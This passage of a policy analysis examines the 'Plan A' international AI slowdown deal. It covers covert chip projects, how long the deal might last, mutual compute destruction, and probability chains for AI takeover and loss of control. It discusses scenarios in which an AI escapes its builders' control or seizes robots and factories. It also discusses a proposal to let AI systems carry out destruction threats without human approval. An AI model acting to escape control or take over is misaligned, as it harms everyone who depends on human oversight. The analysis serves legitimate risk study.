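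The main objection to both is that dangerous AI progress gives no clear signal. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can detect missiles by radar and knows that the other can too. A critical review of AI Futures Project's scenario compares the AI case to one where a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, had to decide whether the missiles were in the air. Neither government could then be sure what would provoke an attack, or that an attack would come when it should. The reviewer expects each government to notice this and worry that the other will destroy its chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if the American economy came to depend on AI chips much more than the Chinese one, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips.

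A covert project makes the signal even harder to read, because the evidence will usually be ambiguous. Once the rival knows the location, though, a small hidden project is an easier target than a national industry, because it has few chips and may be unable to replace them. Its owner also can't protest the loss very strongly after denying that the project existed.

A commenter on Plan A doubted that the threat of open attack would usually matter. Some Americans seriously advocated a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but it never happened. The commenter expects rivals to prefer deniable interference that is too limited to provoke retaliation. Such interference might slow a covert project without ending the deal. But a government could also use it against legal projects, and a victim who could not tell sabotage from an ordinary technical failure would have another source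 of false alarms.

How well deterrence works also depends on what the cheater wants. According to the scenario, a covert project with less than a 10% chance of success would not be worth starting. A reader who quoted this claim on AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might sign the deal and cheat anyway, because the deal slows the United States whether or not the secret project succeeds. The reader is right that the chance of success does not settle the matter, since a government would also consider what it stood to lose. If it expected discovery to bring only some embarrassment and the loss of the hidden chips, a small chance of a decisive lead might well seem worth the attempt.

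The penalty would have to be larger than that to deter such a government, but the other side would also have to be willing to carry it out. The review of AI Futures Project's scenario found that the plan had almost no options between leaders arguing on the telephone and the two countries destroying each other's data centres. One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, had deliberately left governments to handle disputes case by case, and would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one.

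## From capability paths to estimates of takeover and deal breakdown

A simulated path ends in a date, such as 2043 for TED-AI in the covert branch. To turn dates into a probability, modellers run the simulation many times. For each run, they draw the number of hidden chips, the speed of takeoff and the year of discovery from ranges they find plausible. The project's estimated chance of success is the share of runs in which it reaches its goal before anybody finds it.

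A successful project doesn't always lead to an AI takeover, and there is no project at all unless a government starts one. The full chain has four links:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = P(A)\times P(H\mid A)\times P(O\mid A,H)\times P(T\mid A,H,O)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that some state attempts a covert project ($A$), a 35% chance that the project stays hidden long enough ($H$), here ten years at a detection rate of 10% a year, a 50% chance that a hidden project overtakes the legal projects ($O$), and a 50% chance that the AI from a project that overtakes them takes over ($T$). Multiplying these gives about a 4% chance of takeover through a covert project.

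Filling in such a chain from one typical path is risky. The covert branch reaches TED-AI in 2043, so a modeller who looked only at that path would give a covert project no chance of getting there by 2040, even though the project might have many more chips than the branch's 500,000. The table uses the bottom, median and top of Plan A's range for diverted chips, weighted 30%, 40% and 30%, a common shortcut for averaging over an 80% interval. It assumes a detection rate of 10% a year and a research time that starts from the branch's 13 years and falls with the square root of the number of chips.

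| Hidden H100e | Weight | Years to TED-AI | Still hidden by then | Adds to the chance of success by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 30% | 17 | 17% | Nothing, too late |
| 1.5 million | 40% | 7.5 | 45% | 18% |
| 4.2 million | 30% | 4.5 | 62% | 19% |

The total is 37% if a state tries, and about half of that comes from the largest stock. A larger stock is probably easier to find, since it needs more electricity and staff. Doubling the detection rate for the largest stock lowers the total to 29%.

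The Plan A team's own modelling gives a much lower figure, which the team shared in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. It put the chance that a covert project would reach TED-AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. The table would give 10% only if the detection rate were about 28% a year. This gap suggests that the team's estimate depends on fairly good detection, slower progress than the square-root rule implies, or both. It doesn't mean that the team is wrong, because the rule is far cruder than the team's model.

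### What the 20% estimate covers

In the second half of 2026, one of Plan A's authors put the risk from covert projects at around 20% over the first ten years. This is the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on track to overtake it and so forces the other parties to act. AI takeover would also require the last link of the chain, so the 20% is not a probability of takeover. The author called the figure an "all-things-considered" estimate, meaning a personal judgement that takes into account the model and whatever it might have missed, rather than an output of the model.

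The 20% estimate is twice the team's modelled 10%, but the two figures describe different events. The 10% is the chance that a covert project reaches TED-AI during the pause. Such a project has only caught up with the legal projects, so overtaking them undetected should usually be less likely than 10%. The 20% also includes projects that are only on track to overtake. These can force a government to act only if it knows or strongly suspects that they exist, so some of the 20% must come from projects the other side has discovered.

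Much of the 20% must come from projects that the other side finds but doesn't stop, or from an allowance for errors in the model. Even if some government were certain to try, the team's modelling would put the risk from undetected projects at only about 10%, and the same author thinks the chance of either side attempting a significant covert project may be low. The four-link chain leaves out discovered projects, so reproducing the 20% would require adding a separate branch for them.

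### How overtaking could end

The most obvious danger is that the builders lose control of their AI. A covert project would find this hard to avoid because its shortage of chips makes it difficult to use safer but less efficient methods, and it has no outside critics to catch its mistakes. However, it can read all the safety research that the legal companies publish, and it may have a decade to do so.

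There is little to base a probability on. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026, Kokotajlo said that loss of control was more likely than not under current race conditions. If that also held for covert projects, and if in every case in the 20% the project actually overtook, the risk of takeover would be at least 10%.

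Overtaking could also leave one state dominant. The builders would have to keep control of their AI and turn its advantage into power before anyone stopped them, while their rivals had vastly more chips running expert-level AI. A critic in the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement conceded that an AI able to produce an unbeatable army in a basement might manage this. An AI that needed robots and factories first would be easier to stop, though less so under Plan A, where robots and factories already exist.

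The third possibility is that a government discovers a covert project, can't stop it, and resumes racing by raising the legal ceiling to stay ahead. Kokotajlo considers this option an advantage over a complete freeze, because the legal projects can adjust their speed to the threat. He also warns against going too fast, since a covert project probably takes much of its progress from the legal ones and would speed up with them.

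Suppose that half of the 20% ends in racing, a quarter in dominance and a quarter in AI takeover. The direct risk of takeover is then 5%. If half of the races also end in takeover, they add another 5%, for a total of 10%. These shares are invented, but they show why the 20% needs to be split by outcome before anyone compares it with other estimates of takeover risk. The races are also a form of deal breakdown, so the estimate of deal breakdown may already include them.

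### The chance that the deal breaks down

In the scenario's supplement on how the deal might decline, another Plan A author puts the chance that a slowdown agreement collapses or badly degrades within ten years at about 50%. The Plan A team gave the same figure for the period up to 2040. Degrading covers many kinds of problems, such as inspectors losing access or a government ignoring complaints about a dangerous research method.

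The deal could end without anyone cheating. Kokotajlo described a case in which it has worked reasonably well for several years and researchers have made real progress on alignment. The United States then elects a president who is enthusiastic about AI, and American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries doubt it, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies by destroying the world's new data centres. The United States goes ahead, and everybody else hopes for the best. A war over Taiwan could also end the deal.

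The best evidence on how long such a deal might last comes from arms control. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites the START treaties and the nuclear deal with Iran. The table adds four other well-known agreements and counts how long each lasted from the year it took effect.

| Agreement | Years in effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1923–1936) | 13 | Japan gave notice |
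| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972–2002) | 30 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1988–2019) | 31 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violations |
| START I and New START (1994–2026, with a gap) | 30 | Russia suspended participation in 2023, and the treaty expired |
| Agreed Framework with North Korea (1994–2002) | 8 | It collapsed after American accusations of secret enrichment |
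| Iran nuclear deal (2016–2018) | 2 | The United States withdrew |

The six agreements lasted a combined 114 years, which implies that about 5% ended each year, or 42% over ten years. That is fairly close to the author's 50%, though the list is short and someone else might choose different agreements. The list leaves out agreements still in force, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would lower the rate. It also counts only outright endings, and agreements often decay earlier. New START had no inspections for its last six years, after they stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, although the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme while it was a party.

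The United States left the Iran deal even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that verification would not be enough to sustain Plan A either. Monitoring can help establish whether a country has broken a rule, but it gives neither government a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders, technology and relative power change. Friedman adds that Plan A's "trustless" verification still requires a good deal of trust, for example that the other side has declared its chips honestly and won't use inspections for spying.

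North Korea shows how closely the two risks are related. The United States accused it of running a covert enrichment programme, and the collapse of the agreement freed it to restart plutonium production openly. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A historian could count this as a covert project, a deal breakdown or both.

### Dry tinder

When an arms control treaty fails, the parties usually return to roughly their earlier position. Under Plan A they might end up in a worse one, because the legal stock of chips keeps growing while the deal holds. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares these chips to flammable structures that a city builds while it holds back a fire. If the deal fails, the race that follows will be much faster than the one the deal prevented.

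Davidson takes his numbers from the Plan A team. Compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and about 100-fold again by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes takeoff about five times faster. A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would then last about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that research depends on more than chips. If an experiment takes a week, no amount of computing power will give the result sooner. To fit a year of progress into a day, AI systems would have to get around almost every such delay immediately, with no chance to test whether their shortcuts worked. This makes the figure for 2040 hard to believe, but it is less of a problem for the 2033 figure. In the interview, Kokotajlo suggested that a project one year from superintelligence in 2029 might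 be only about a month away in 2033, roughly a 12-fold speed-up.

If research speed depends more strongly on chips, one of the two risks rises and the other falls. In the formula for the covert project's delay, research speed scales as compute to the power $a$. If ten times the chips gives five times the speed, $a$ is about 0.7.

| Value of $a$ | Covert project's time for one year of legal work (200-fold shortage) | Speed-up of a race in 2033 | Speed-up of a race in 2040 |
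|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 years | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.7 | 41 years | 25-fold | 630-fold |

If chips matter as much as Davidson's numbers imply, a covert project with few chips is a weak threat and a breakdown of the deal is a severe one, but if chips matter much less, the covert project is more dangerous and a breakdown less so. Anyone who assumes that chips matter little when estimating the covert risk, and a lot when estimating the danger of a renewed race, will exaggerate at least one of the two.

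Davidson's objection also applies to software, because a government that left the deal could immediately adopt every published method that regulators had forbidden. As more companies and countries acquire enough chips for a very fast takeoff, more parties might start one in secret on their declared hardware, and each might be tempted to go first for fear that another would.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an ordinary race were 99% likely to end in human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could raise that risk by at most one percentage point. But if a shortage of chips would have kept takeoff slow, with a 10% risk of extinction, the extra chips could cause a fast takeoff that would not otherwise have happened.

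### Whether governments would destroy the chips

The Plan A team's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The two countries would place new data centres within each other's reach and use chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival government. If the deal failed, both sides would lose their new chips and return to protected reserves equal to what they had before the deal. Ideally, the race would then resume at its old speed.

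Davidson doubts that this would work. The takeoff might last only two weeks, so the other side would have to detect the violation and destroy the chips within days. Kokotajlo answered a similar worry by proposing total research transparency. If data centres publish logs of their research as it happens, rival companies and governments can notice a dangerous project at once, and a cheater can't wait for the inspectors to leave and then work undisturbed for a month. This helps with detection as long as nobody falsifies the logs, but it doesn't make governments decide faster.

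Davidson worries most about the decision to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects the other to retaliate. Similarly, China might not destroy American data centres because it expects the United States to destroy Chinese ones, and the American defection would then go unpunished. China could also lose ground by acting, because in the scenario it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040 but only a tenth as much in the protected reserves. Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough either, because robots and chip factories could soon replace them, so governments might have to destroy most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval, which would make it more credible but seems very dangerous if one of them made a mistake.

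*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out a related weakness. Each country would give its rival the power to cripple its economy, and leaders might find that concrete danger harder to accept than the diffuse, uncertain risk of an AI takeover.

Kokotajlo agreed that governments might not go through with destroying the chips. He said the loss was large on purpose, so that no country would destroy chips over a trade dispute, and that a government would still accept it to prevent something worse. He added that if governments held back, it would be because they thought the risk was fairly low, and the world would be better off than it is now. This reply assumes that governments would judge the risk correctly, but in the same interview he said his team's number one concern was regulators approving something dangerous.

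Davidson leans towards a different plan, in which governments stop the growth of compute and let software improve slowly. If that went badly, they could still allow more chips later, whereas valuable data centres would be very hard to get rid of once built. Kokotajlo called this plan very reasonable and said he would be happy with it, but he still preferred more chips. This was partly because chips are easier to give up than algorithms and leave room for safer methods, and partly because a new kind of AI might break existing alignment methods.

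Like Lightcone's similar proposal, Davidson's plan has the drawback that software leaks to covert projects. To limit the leaks, he suggests improving security and favouring methods that work only at a large scale or on the legal projects' own hardware. Even with these measures, his plan would lower the danger from deal breakdown partly by accepting more danger from covert projects. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer.

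Davidson also worries about who would win a renewed race. Plan A lets China nearly catch up in chips and gives it all the published algorithms, so China would enter the race in a much stronger position than today. He thinks Chinese dominance would probably lead to a single global dictator, but he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the chance of this outcome.

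### Which risk is larger

The author of the 20% estimate considers deal breakdown the bigger and more underrated of the two risks. To compare them over different periods, it helps to convert both ten-year figures to yearly rates:

$$r = 1-(1-P)^{1/10}$$

Here $P$ is the probability over ten years and $r$ is the constant yearly rate that would produce it. The 20% risk of overtaking becomes 2.2% a year and the 50% risk of breakdown becomes 6.7%. At those rates, a five-year deal would have an 11% risk of overtaking and a 29% risk of breakdown. Over 20 years the risks would be 36% and 75%.

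A constant rate is reasonable for breakdown, because a quarrel or an election can come in any year. It fits covert projects badly because they need years to build up. In the earlier table, only a project with the largest stock could reach TED-AI within five years. Shortening the deal from ten years to five would therefore probably reduce the covert risk by more than these rates imply.

The size of each risk also depends on how bad the outcome would be. The author roughly estimates that outcomes after deal breakdown are 1.3 times better than outcomes after a covert project, and argues that this difference is too small to outweigh the gap between 50% and 20%. The argument should instead compare how much worse each outcome is than success.

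The same author gives a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A a 95% chance of leading to a great future, so let the value of success be 0.95. If $c$ is the value after a covert project overtakes, the value after deal breakdown is $1.3c$. The expected losses are

$$L_{\text{covert}} = 0.2\,(0.95-c), \qquad L_{\text{breakdown}} = 0.5\,(0.95-1.3c)$$

Breakdown is the larger risk whenever $c$ is below about 0.63.

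| Value after a covert project | Value after breakdown | Expected loss from covert projects | Expected loss from breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.150 | 0.345 |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.110 | 0.215 |
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.070 | 0.085 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.050 | 0.020 |

In the last row, breakdown is the smaller risk despite being two and a half times as likely, because its outcome is nearly as good as success. The author probably does not have this case in mind. The author gives an unrestricted race a 20% chance of leading to a great future, and a ten-year slowdown that relies on crude limits on compute a 50% chance. If overtaking by a covert project is about as bad as an unrestricted race, $c$ is around 0.2 and breakdown is more than twice as large a risk as overtaking. For the two risks to be equal, the chance of overtaking would have to be 46% instead of 20%.

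The factor of 1.3 is much less certain than the arithmetic. If Davidson is right about dry tinder and governments don't destroy their chips, a race after breakdown could be worse than being overtaken by a covert project, and breakdown would be the larger risk at any value of $c$ below 0.95. If most breakdowns are mild, the factor should be higher and the conclusion is less secure. The calculation also treats the two events as separate, although discovering a covert project can end a deal.

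### The 15% chance of catastrophe

Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of the interview. This is lower than the 20% risk from covert projects alone, but the two estimates are compatible because a covert project could overtake without causing a catastrophe. The 15% also includes dangers that involve neither a covert project nor the end of the deal, such as regulators approving an unsafe system.

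The 15% is harder to reconcile with the estimate for deal breakdown. If half of all deals break down and half of those cases end in loss of control, the risk from breakdown alone is 25%. Even if nothing else could go wrong, the total would stay within 15% only if no more than 30% of breakdowns ended in loss of control. Yet Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not in today's race.

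The simplest explanation is that these numbers come from different people. The 50% is a co-author's estimate, and Kokotajlo may think a breakdown is less likely. Part of the explanation may also be that the 50% includes deals that decay without a full race. If a race did follow, several years of alignment research would make it safer than one today, and destroying the new chips would slow it down. The 95% chance of a great future comes from the same person as the 20% estimate, and it applies only if the plan runs its course. If the 20% and 50% outcomes never occurred together, the plan would run its course in only 30% of cases.

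## Which assumptions move the estimates most

Estimates of the danger from covert projects depend on a few very uncertain inputs, which can be varied one at a time from a simple base case. Suppose that a covert project has 500,000 H100e, and that the work left to reach superintelligence would take a racing laboratory one year but takes the covert project 14 years because it has fewer chips. If the other side has a 10% chance of finding the project each year, the project has a 23% chance of finishing undetected. The 10% is illustrative, so the percentages here are more useful for comparing assumptions than for forecasting.

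### How strongly progress depends on chips

The 14-year estimate comes from a 200-fold shortage of chips and an exponent $a$ of 0.5. Small changes to this exponent have large effects. If $a$ is 0.3, the project needs about 5 years and has a 60% chance of finishing undetected. If $a$ is 0.7, it needs about 41 years and the chance falls to 1%.

Those two values are illustrative, but the Plan A team has published an estimate of its own. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess that cutting research compute tenfold makes takeoff six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. A sixfold slowdown corresponds to

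$$a = \log_{10} 6 \approx 0.78$$

and the interval corresponds to values from 0.54 to 0.90.

| Slowdown from a tenfold cut in chips | Value of $a$ | One year's work with a 200-fold shortage | One year's work with a 30-fold shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (illustrative) | 0.3 | 5 years | 3 years |
| 3.2-fold (illustrative) | 0.5 | 14 years | 5.5 years |
| 3.5-fold (bottom of the team's interval) | 0.54 | 18 years | 6 years |
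| 5-fold (the figure Davidson used) | 0.7 | 41 years | 11 years |
| 6-fold (the team's best guess) | 0.78 | 62 years | 14 years |
| 8-fold (top of the team's interval) | 0.90 | 120 years | 22 years |

The team's best guess helps explain the dates in the covert branch. With a 200-fold chip shortage, a project that started in 2030 would finish in the 2090s, far later than in the branch. With a 30-fold shortage, which is the gap between a covert project and one leading laboratory before the deal, it would finish in 2044, as in the branch. The team's factor is probably higher than 0.5 because it covers everything that a chip shortage slows down, including training the AI that does the research.

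The match holds only if the 30-fold figure refers to a project as small as the branch's. If the team meant its median project, which has 1.5 million H100e, the branch's project would have one-ninetieth of the chips it needs and would take about 33 years.

With a 30-fold shortage, the team's 80% interval runs from 6 to 22 years, and the chance of finishing undetected falls from 51% to 10% across that range. That is a wide range for one parameter, and there is a 20% chance that the value lies outside the interval.

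The team attributes most of this uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving now. The faster it is improving at today's companies, the more dangerous hidden chips are. With a 30-fold shortage, a covert project also has to make its software 30 times as efficient. That would take a laboratory about a year and a half if laboratories improve their software tenfold a year, or about three years if they improve it threefold. The covert project would take longer in either case.

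### How close AI is when the deal begins

In the base case, the covert project takes 14 months to do each month of work that remains when the deal begins. So if governments sign six months later and companies race in the meantime, the covert project finishes seven years sooner.

| Work left for a racing laboratory (illustrative) | Time the covert project needs | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
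| Two years | 28 years | 5% |
| One year | 14 years | 23% |
| Six months | 7 years | 48% |
| Three months | 3.5 years | 69% |

Plan A has no published table like this one, but the table fits the view in Plan A that covert projects are much more worrying once the Automated Coder exists. In the scenario, the deal begins in 2029, about a year before that milestone.

That timing now looks optimistic. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028. In July, when a reader asked about his timelines in the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, he answered 2028 or 2029. If the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028, a deal would have to begin in mid-2027 to be a year ahead of it, and a deal in 2029 would come too late.

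Recent tests of coding ability support the earlier dates. METR's November report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete half the time, is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach a full working year (2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028. This extrapolation is crude, and Kwa's objection that time horizon is poorly defined applies to it too.

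Judgement seems to lag behind coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI on coding and mathematics by checking answers automatically, but automatic checking is much harder for a task such as choosing a research direction.

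An Automated Coder must do all the coding but does not need good research judgement, so it could arrive while a fair amount of work towards TED-AI remained. The AI Futures Project estimates 1.5 years between the two milestones. In the base case, that would become 21 years for a covert project, even if the deal began on the day the Automated Coder appeared. The authors worry about a late start, which suggests that they expect a hidden Automated Coder to make up for missing chips better than this simple rule allows.

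*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in early November. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI, less than a year away.

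METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. That is important for forecasting a race, but it is little help in forecasting a covert project, because Anthropic has a large and growing supply of chips.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. The redactions would make it harder for governments to start a deal at the right moment, since they would need to know how close the leading company was to the Automated Coder. Anthropic's reason also gives some support to Plan A's assumption that a follower gains a good deal from a leader's methods.

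### A much more efficient algorithm

Takeoff models assume that software improves fairly smoothly. A reader of *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* pointed out that the hidden chips might already be enough for superintelligence if somebody knew how to use them. The reader estimated that the median hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e performs between 1.5 million and 6 million petaFLOP per second (one petaFLOP is a million billion basic calculations), and that a human brain needs about one petaFLOP per second.

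The reader imagined a covert project that simulates a brain at 100 times normal speed. The brain would grow from birth to age 25 in three months, and the project could then train copies in 10,000 specialities. Running 10,000 copies at that speed takes a million petaFLOP per second, which the median stock could provide. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but the argument would hold even if a brain needed 100 times as much, because the stock could still run at least 15,000 brains at normal speed.

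A reader made a similar point in the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, using numbers from *AI 2027*. The company in that scenario used about $4\times10^{28}$ calculations to produce its superintelligent AI, Agent-5, with its chips running at 30% of their maximum rate. At one petaFLOP per second for each H100e, the median covert project could perform that many calculations in just under three years, and the covert branch's project could do so in eight and a half years.

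Both arguments show that a covert project's main problem is not knowing how to build a superintelligence. It would spend most of its 14 years finding out, so a single discovery could remove most of the delay.

Someone on the Plan A side replied that such discoveries are rare. Researchers have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. This person would worry more if somebody could explain why Plan A would put much more effort into such a search than the world does now, and allowed that advances in neuroscience might make the search easier.

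Plan A itself might give a covert project a more efficient kind of AI. In the 2030s, the plan has millions or even billions of expert-level AIs working on science, and some of them would presumably study the brain. Astral Codex Ten also describes a hope that alignment researchers will replace present-day machine learning with a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove safe. If they succeed, the new kind of AI might also happen to be efficient, and under total research transparency a covert project could read about it. Plan A's regulators could reject the discovery but could not stop a covert project from using it.

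Another reply was that the brain comparison supports Plan A's approach. If the hidden chips are already sufficient, the world should avoid finding better algorithms and get its progress from legal chips. This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a deal that lets software improve freely, but a weak answer to anyone who thinks better algorithms will be found anyway.

One commenter on the announcement thought it probably would, and called for restrictions on publishing and teaching advanced AI methods. The commenter argued that limits on giant data centres would fail once an algorithm needed only modest hardware, and quoted the researcher Steve Byrnes, who expects that tens of thousands of groups could then train a superintelligence. Openness has helped AI progress before. Google could have kept the transformer secret but published it, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their models on that design.

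The commenter cited radar as a precedent, where the United States has restricted publication of sensitive military research since the Second World War. Another commenter cited cryptography, where American export controls failed completely in the 1990s. Cryptography seems the closer comparison, because an AI algorithm is also information that many people could understand and use with ordinary equipment.

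A Plan A author replied that restricting what researchers may tell each other would have some benefits, but would also make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and the companies' safety arguments, on top of the usual harms of restricting speech. The author was open to stricter rules if there were political will and a way to reduce these harms. Such rules would do little against covert projects, because the two governments enforcing them would still learn about any discovery.

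Even a small chance of such a discovery affects the estimates. Suppose a covert project starts in 2030 and has a 10% chance of being detected each year. If the discovery is equally likely to come at any time in the first ten years, the chance that the project is still hidden when it comes is about 62%. A 5% chance of a discovery in that decade would add about 3 percentage points to the project's chance of success. A 20% chance would add about 12 points, which is more than the roughly 10% total chance the team modelled for a project reaching TED-AI undetected by 2040. The person who compared AI with cryptography wanted the plan to include monitoring whether advanced AI still needs huge amounts of compute, and to treat a change as the main warning sign.

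### Whether a government would cheat

The estimated chance of takeover is proportional to the chance that some state starts a covert project. In the illustrative four-link chain, a 50% chance of an attempt gives about a 4% chance of takeover, a 10% chance gives just under 1%, and a 90% chance gives 8%.

One critic of Plan A thinks a covert project is unlikely, because the fear that would lead governments to sign would also keep them from cheating. The critic also doubts that anyone else could hide 100,000 chips. The opposing argument is that each government still gains power by slightly exceeding the agreed limit.

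These arguments are partly about different kinds of cheating. Suppose a successful covert project gives a government a gain $G$ if it keeps control of its AI and a loss $C$ if it does not. Let $t$ be the chance of losing control. Leaving aside any penalty for getting caught, the project is worth attempting only if

$$(1-t)\,G > t\,C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad t < \frac{G}{G+C}$$

If leaders think losing control would be four times as bad as dominance would be good, they will go ahead only if they estimate $t$ at below 20%. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not in today's race. Leaders who believed the same of their own secret project would not go ahead with it, even if they cared only about themselves.

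Fear deters small violations much less than large ones. An AI slightly above the limit carries only slightly more risk, while the government keeps all of the extra power. The incentive argument is therefore a strong explanation of why a government might run a modest secret programme, but a weaker one of why it would race to superintelligence in secret. But a modest programme already has hidden chips and staff, and later leaders with less fear could expand it.

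It also matters who in the government decides. A commenter on the announcement objected that Plan A treats China as a single actor with one interest. The deal might make ordinary Chinese citizens far richer while reducing the power of Xi Jinping and the people around him, who would be the ones signing it. Another commenter replied that those leaders are currently losing the race and would be in more danger without a deal. That gives them a reason to sign the deal but not to keep to it, and leaders who feared losing power might want a secret project as insurance.

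Military competition adds another motive for covert projects. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* leaves open whether the two countries should agree to limit weapons designed by AI. Either country might gain an advantage by secretly breaking such an agreement, but without one they might end up in an arms race that could destroy the planet.

The number of possible cheaters would also grow during the deal. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%, according to Forethought. The critic's assumption that only two governments could hide enough chips is reasonable for 2029, but becomes less so every year that Plan A succeeds.

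Nobody has good evidence on any of this. The person making the incentive argument accepted that countries sometimes keep their word out of honour, but pointed out that honour is a different motive from fear.

### Deals that limit or destroy chips

The critic who doubts that governments would cheat also prefers a different deal, in which governments would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip the factories, and would break up the teams that know how to build them. The critic estimates that rebuilding all this and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement if it failed.

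A hidden stock of a given size would be a very different fraction of the legal stock under such a deal. The table starts from a world stock of 200 million H100e in 2029 and assumes that 100,000 hidden chips survive until 2040. The Plan A figure uses the growth rates Davidson took from the team, and the other two legal stocks are illustrative.

| Deal | Legal stock in 2040 | Hidden stock as a share of the legal stock |
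|---|---|---|
| Plan A, with rapid growth | 2 trillion H100e | 1 in 20 million |
| Compute frozen at its 2029 level | 200 million H100e | 1 in 2,000 |
| All but 1% of chips destroyed | 2 million H100e | 1 in 20 |

Kokotajlo's reply to the critic depends on this difference. He argues that a small hidden stock of chips gives more advantage once the world has given up its chip industry. A country with 100,000 hidden chips might then be the only one close to automating AI research, while talks on how to restart AI safely continue without agreement.

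The critic replies that a secret AI would be easier to stop in a world without robots and factories for it to seize. Destroying chips makes it easier for a covert project to overtake the legal limit but harder for its AI to turn that lead into a takeover. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether a superintelligence needs heavy industry to take over, which nobody knows.

Kokotajlo's reply also fits badly with his own team's estimate of how much chips affect the speed of progress. In his thought experiment, a project with 100,000 chips gets within a few years of automating AI research by 2040 and probably reaches superintelligence a few years after that. But if 500,000 chips need 14 years and a tenfold cut in chips makes progress six times slower, then 100,000 chips should need about 49 years. A covert project under this deal would also have no new legal research to copy. Kokotajlo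 was thinking aloud and did not claim to report a model result. Still, anyone who accepts the team's best guess should worry much less than he does about a small hidden stock of chips in a world without a chip industry.

Destroying the factories would also make it harder for a covert project to replace failed chips. How long it would stay harder depends on how quickly a determined state could rebuild. One commenter noted that China has been trying to build its own version of the most advanced chipmaking machines since about 2019. Its engineers, some of whom had worked for the Dutch company that makes them, reportedly completed a prototype in 2025, and the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028. That suggests developing the machines takes nearly a decade, even with state support and experienced staff. Rebuilding in secret would probably take longer.

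Another commenter thought hidden chip stocks might shrink for social reasons during a long pause. Hiding chips could become more shameful, new officials might reveal what their predecessors had done, and some owners might sell to a government programme that bought chips to destroy them. If so, governments could eventually restart AI development with much less hardware than in 2029, and takeoff would be slower. This would take decades, though, and Plan A expresses doubt that any deal would hold that long.

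Under the milder version of the idea, which restricts chip supply but lets software improve, more of the legal projects' progress leaks to covert projects. But if the team's sixfold estimate is right, restricting chips slows legal research a great deal, so a covert project has less to copy.

### Ranking the assumptions

The authors' own intuitions about covert projects differed, and *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that the team continues "to have substantial uncertainty".

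To put the estimates on a common scale, suppose there is a 50% chance that some state attempts a covert project. The base case then gives an 11% chance that a project exists and reaches superintelligence undetected, with no deadline. The table changes one assumption at a time and lists the largest effects first. In the rows for hidden chips and for the slowdown, the base case's 14 years is calculated differently, from a 30-fold shortage and the team's sixfold slowdown. With a 200-fold shortage, the slowdown row would range only from almost zero to 8%. The ranges are not equally likely, since some are the team's 80% intervals and others are illustrative.

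Changing one assumption at a time also doesn't show the effect of changing several together. If a covert project had 4.2 million H100e and only three months of work left, it would need about eight months to finish.

| Assumption | Range | Source of the range | Chance of undetected success | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far more efficient algorithm | None, or one that lets the project finish within a year | Illustrative | 11% to 45% | Very poor: a comparison with the brain against a low base rate |
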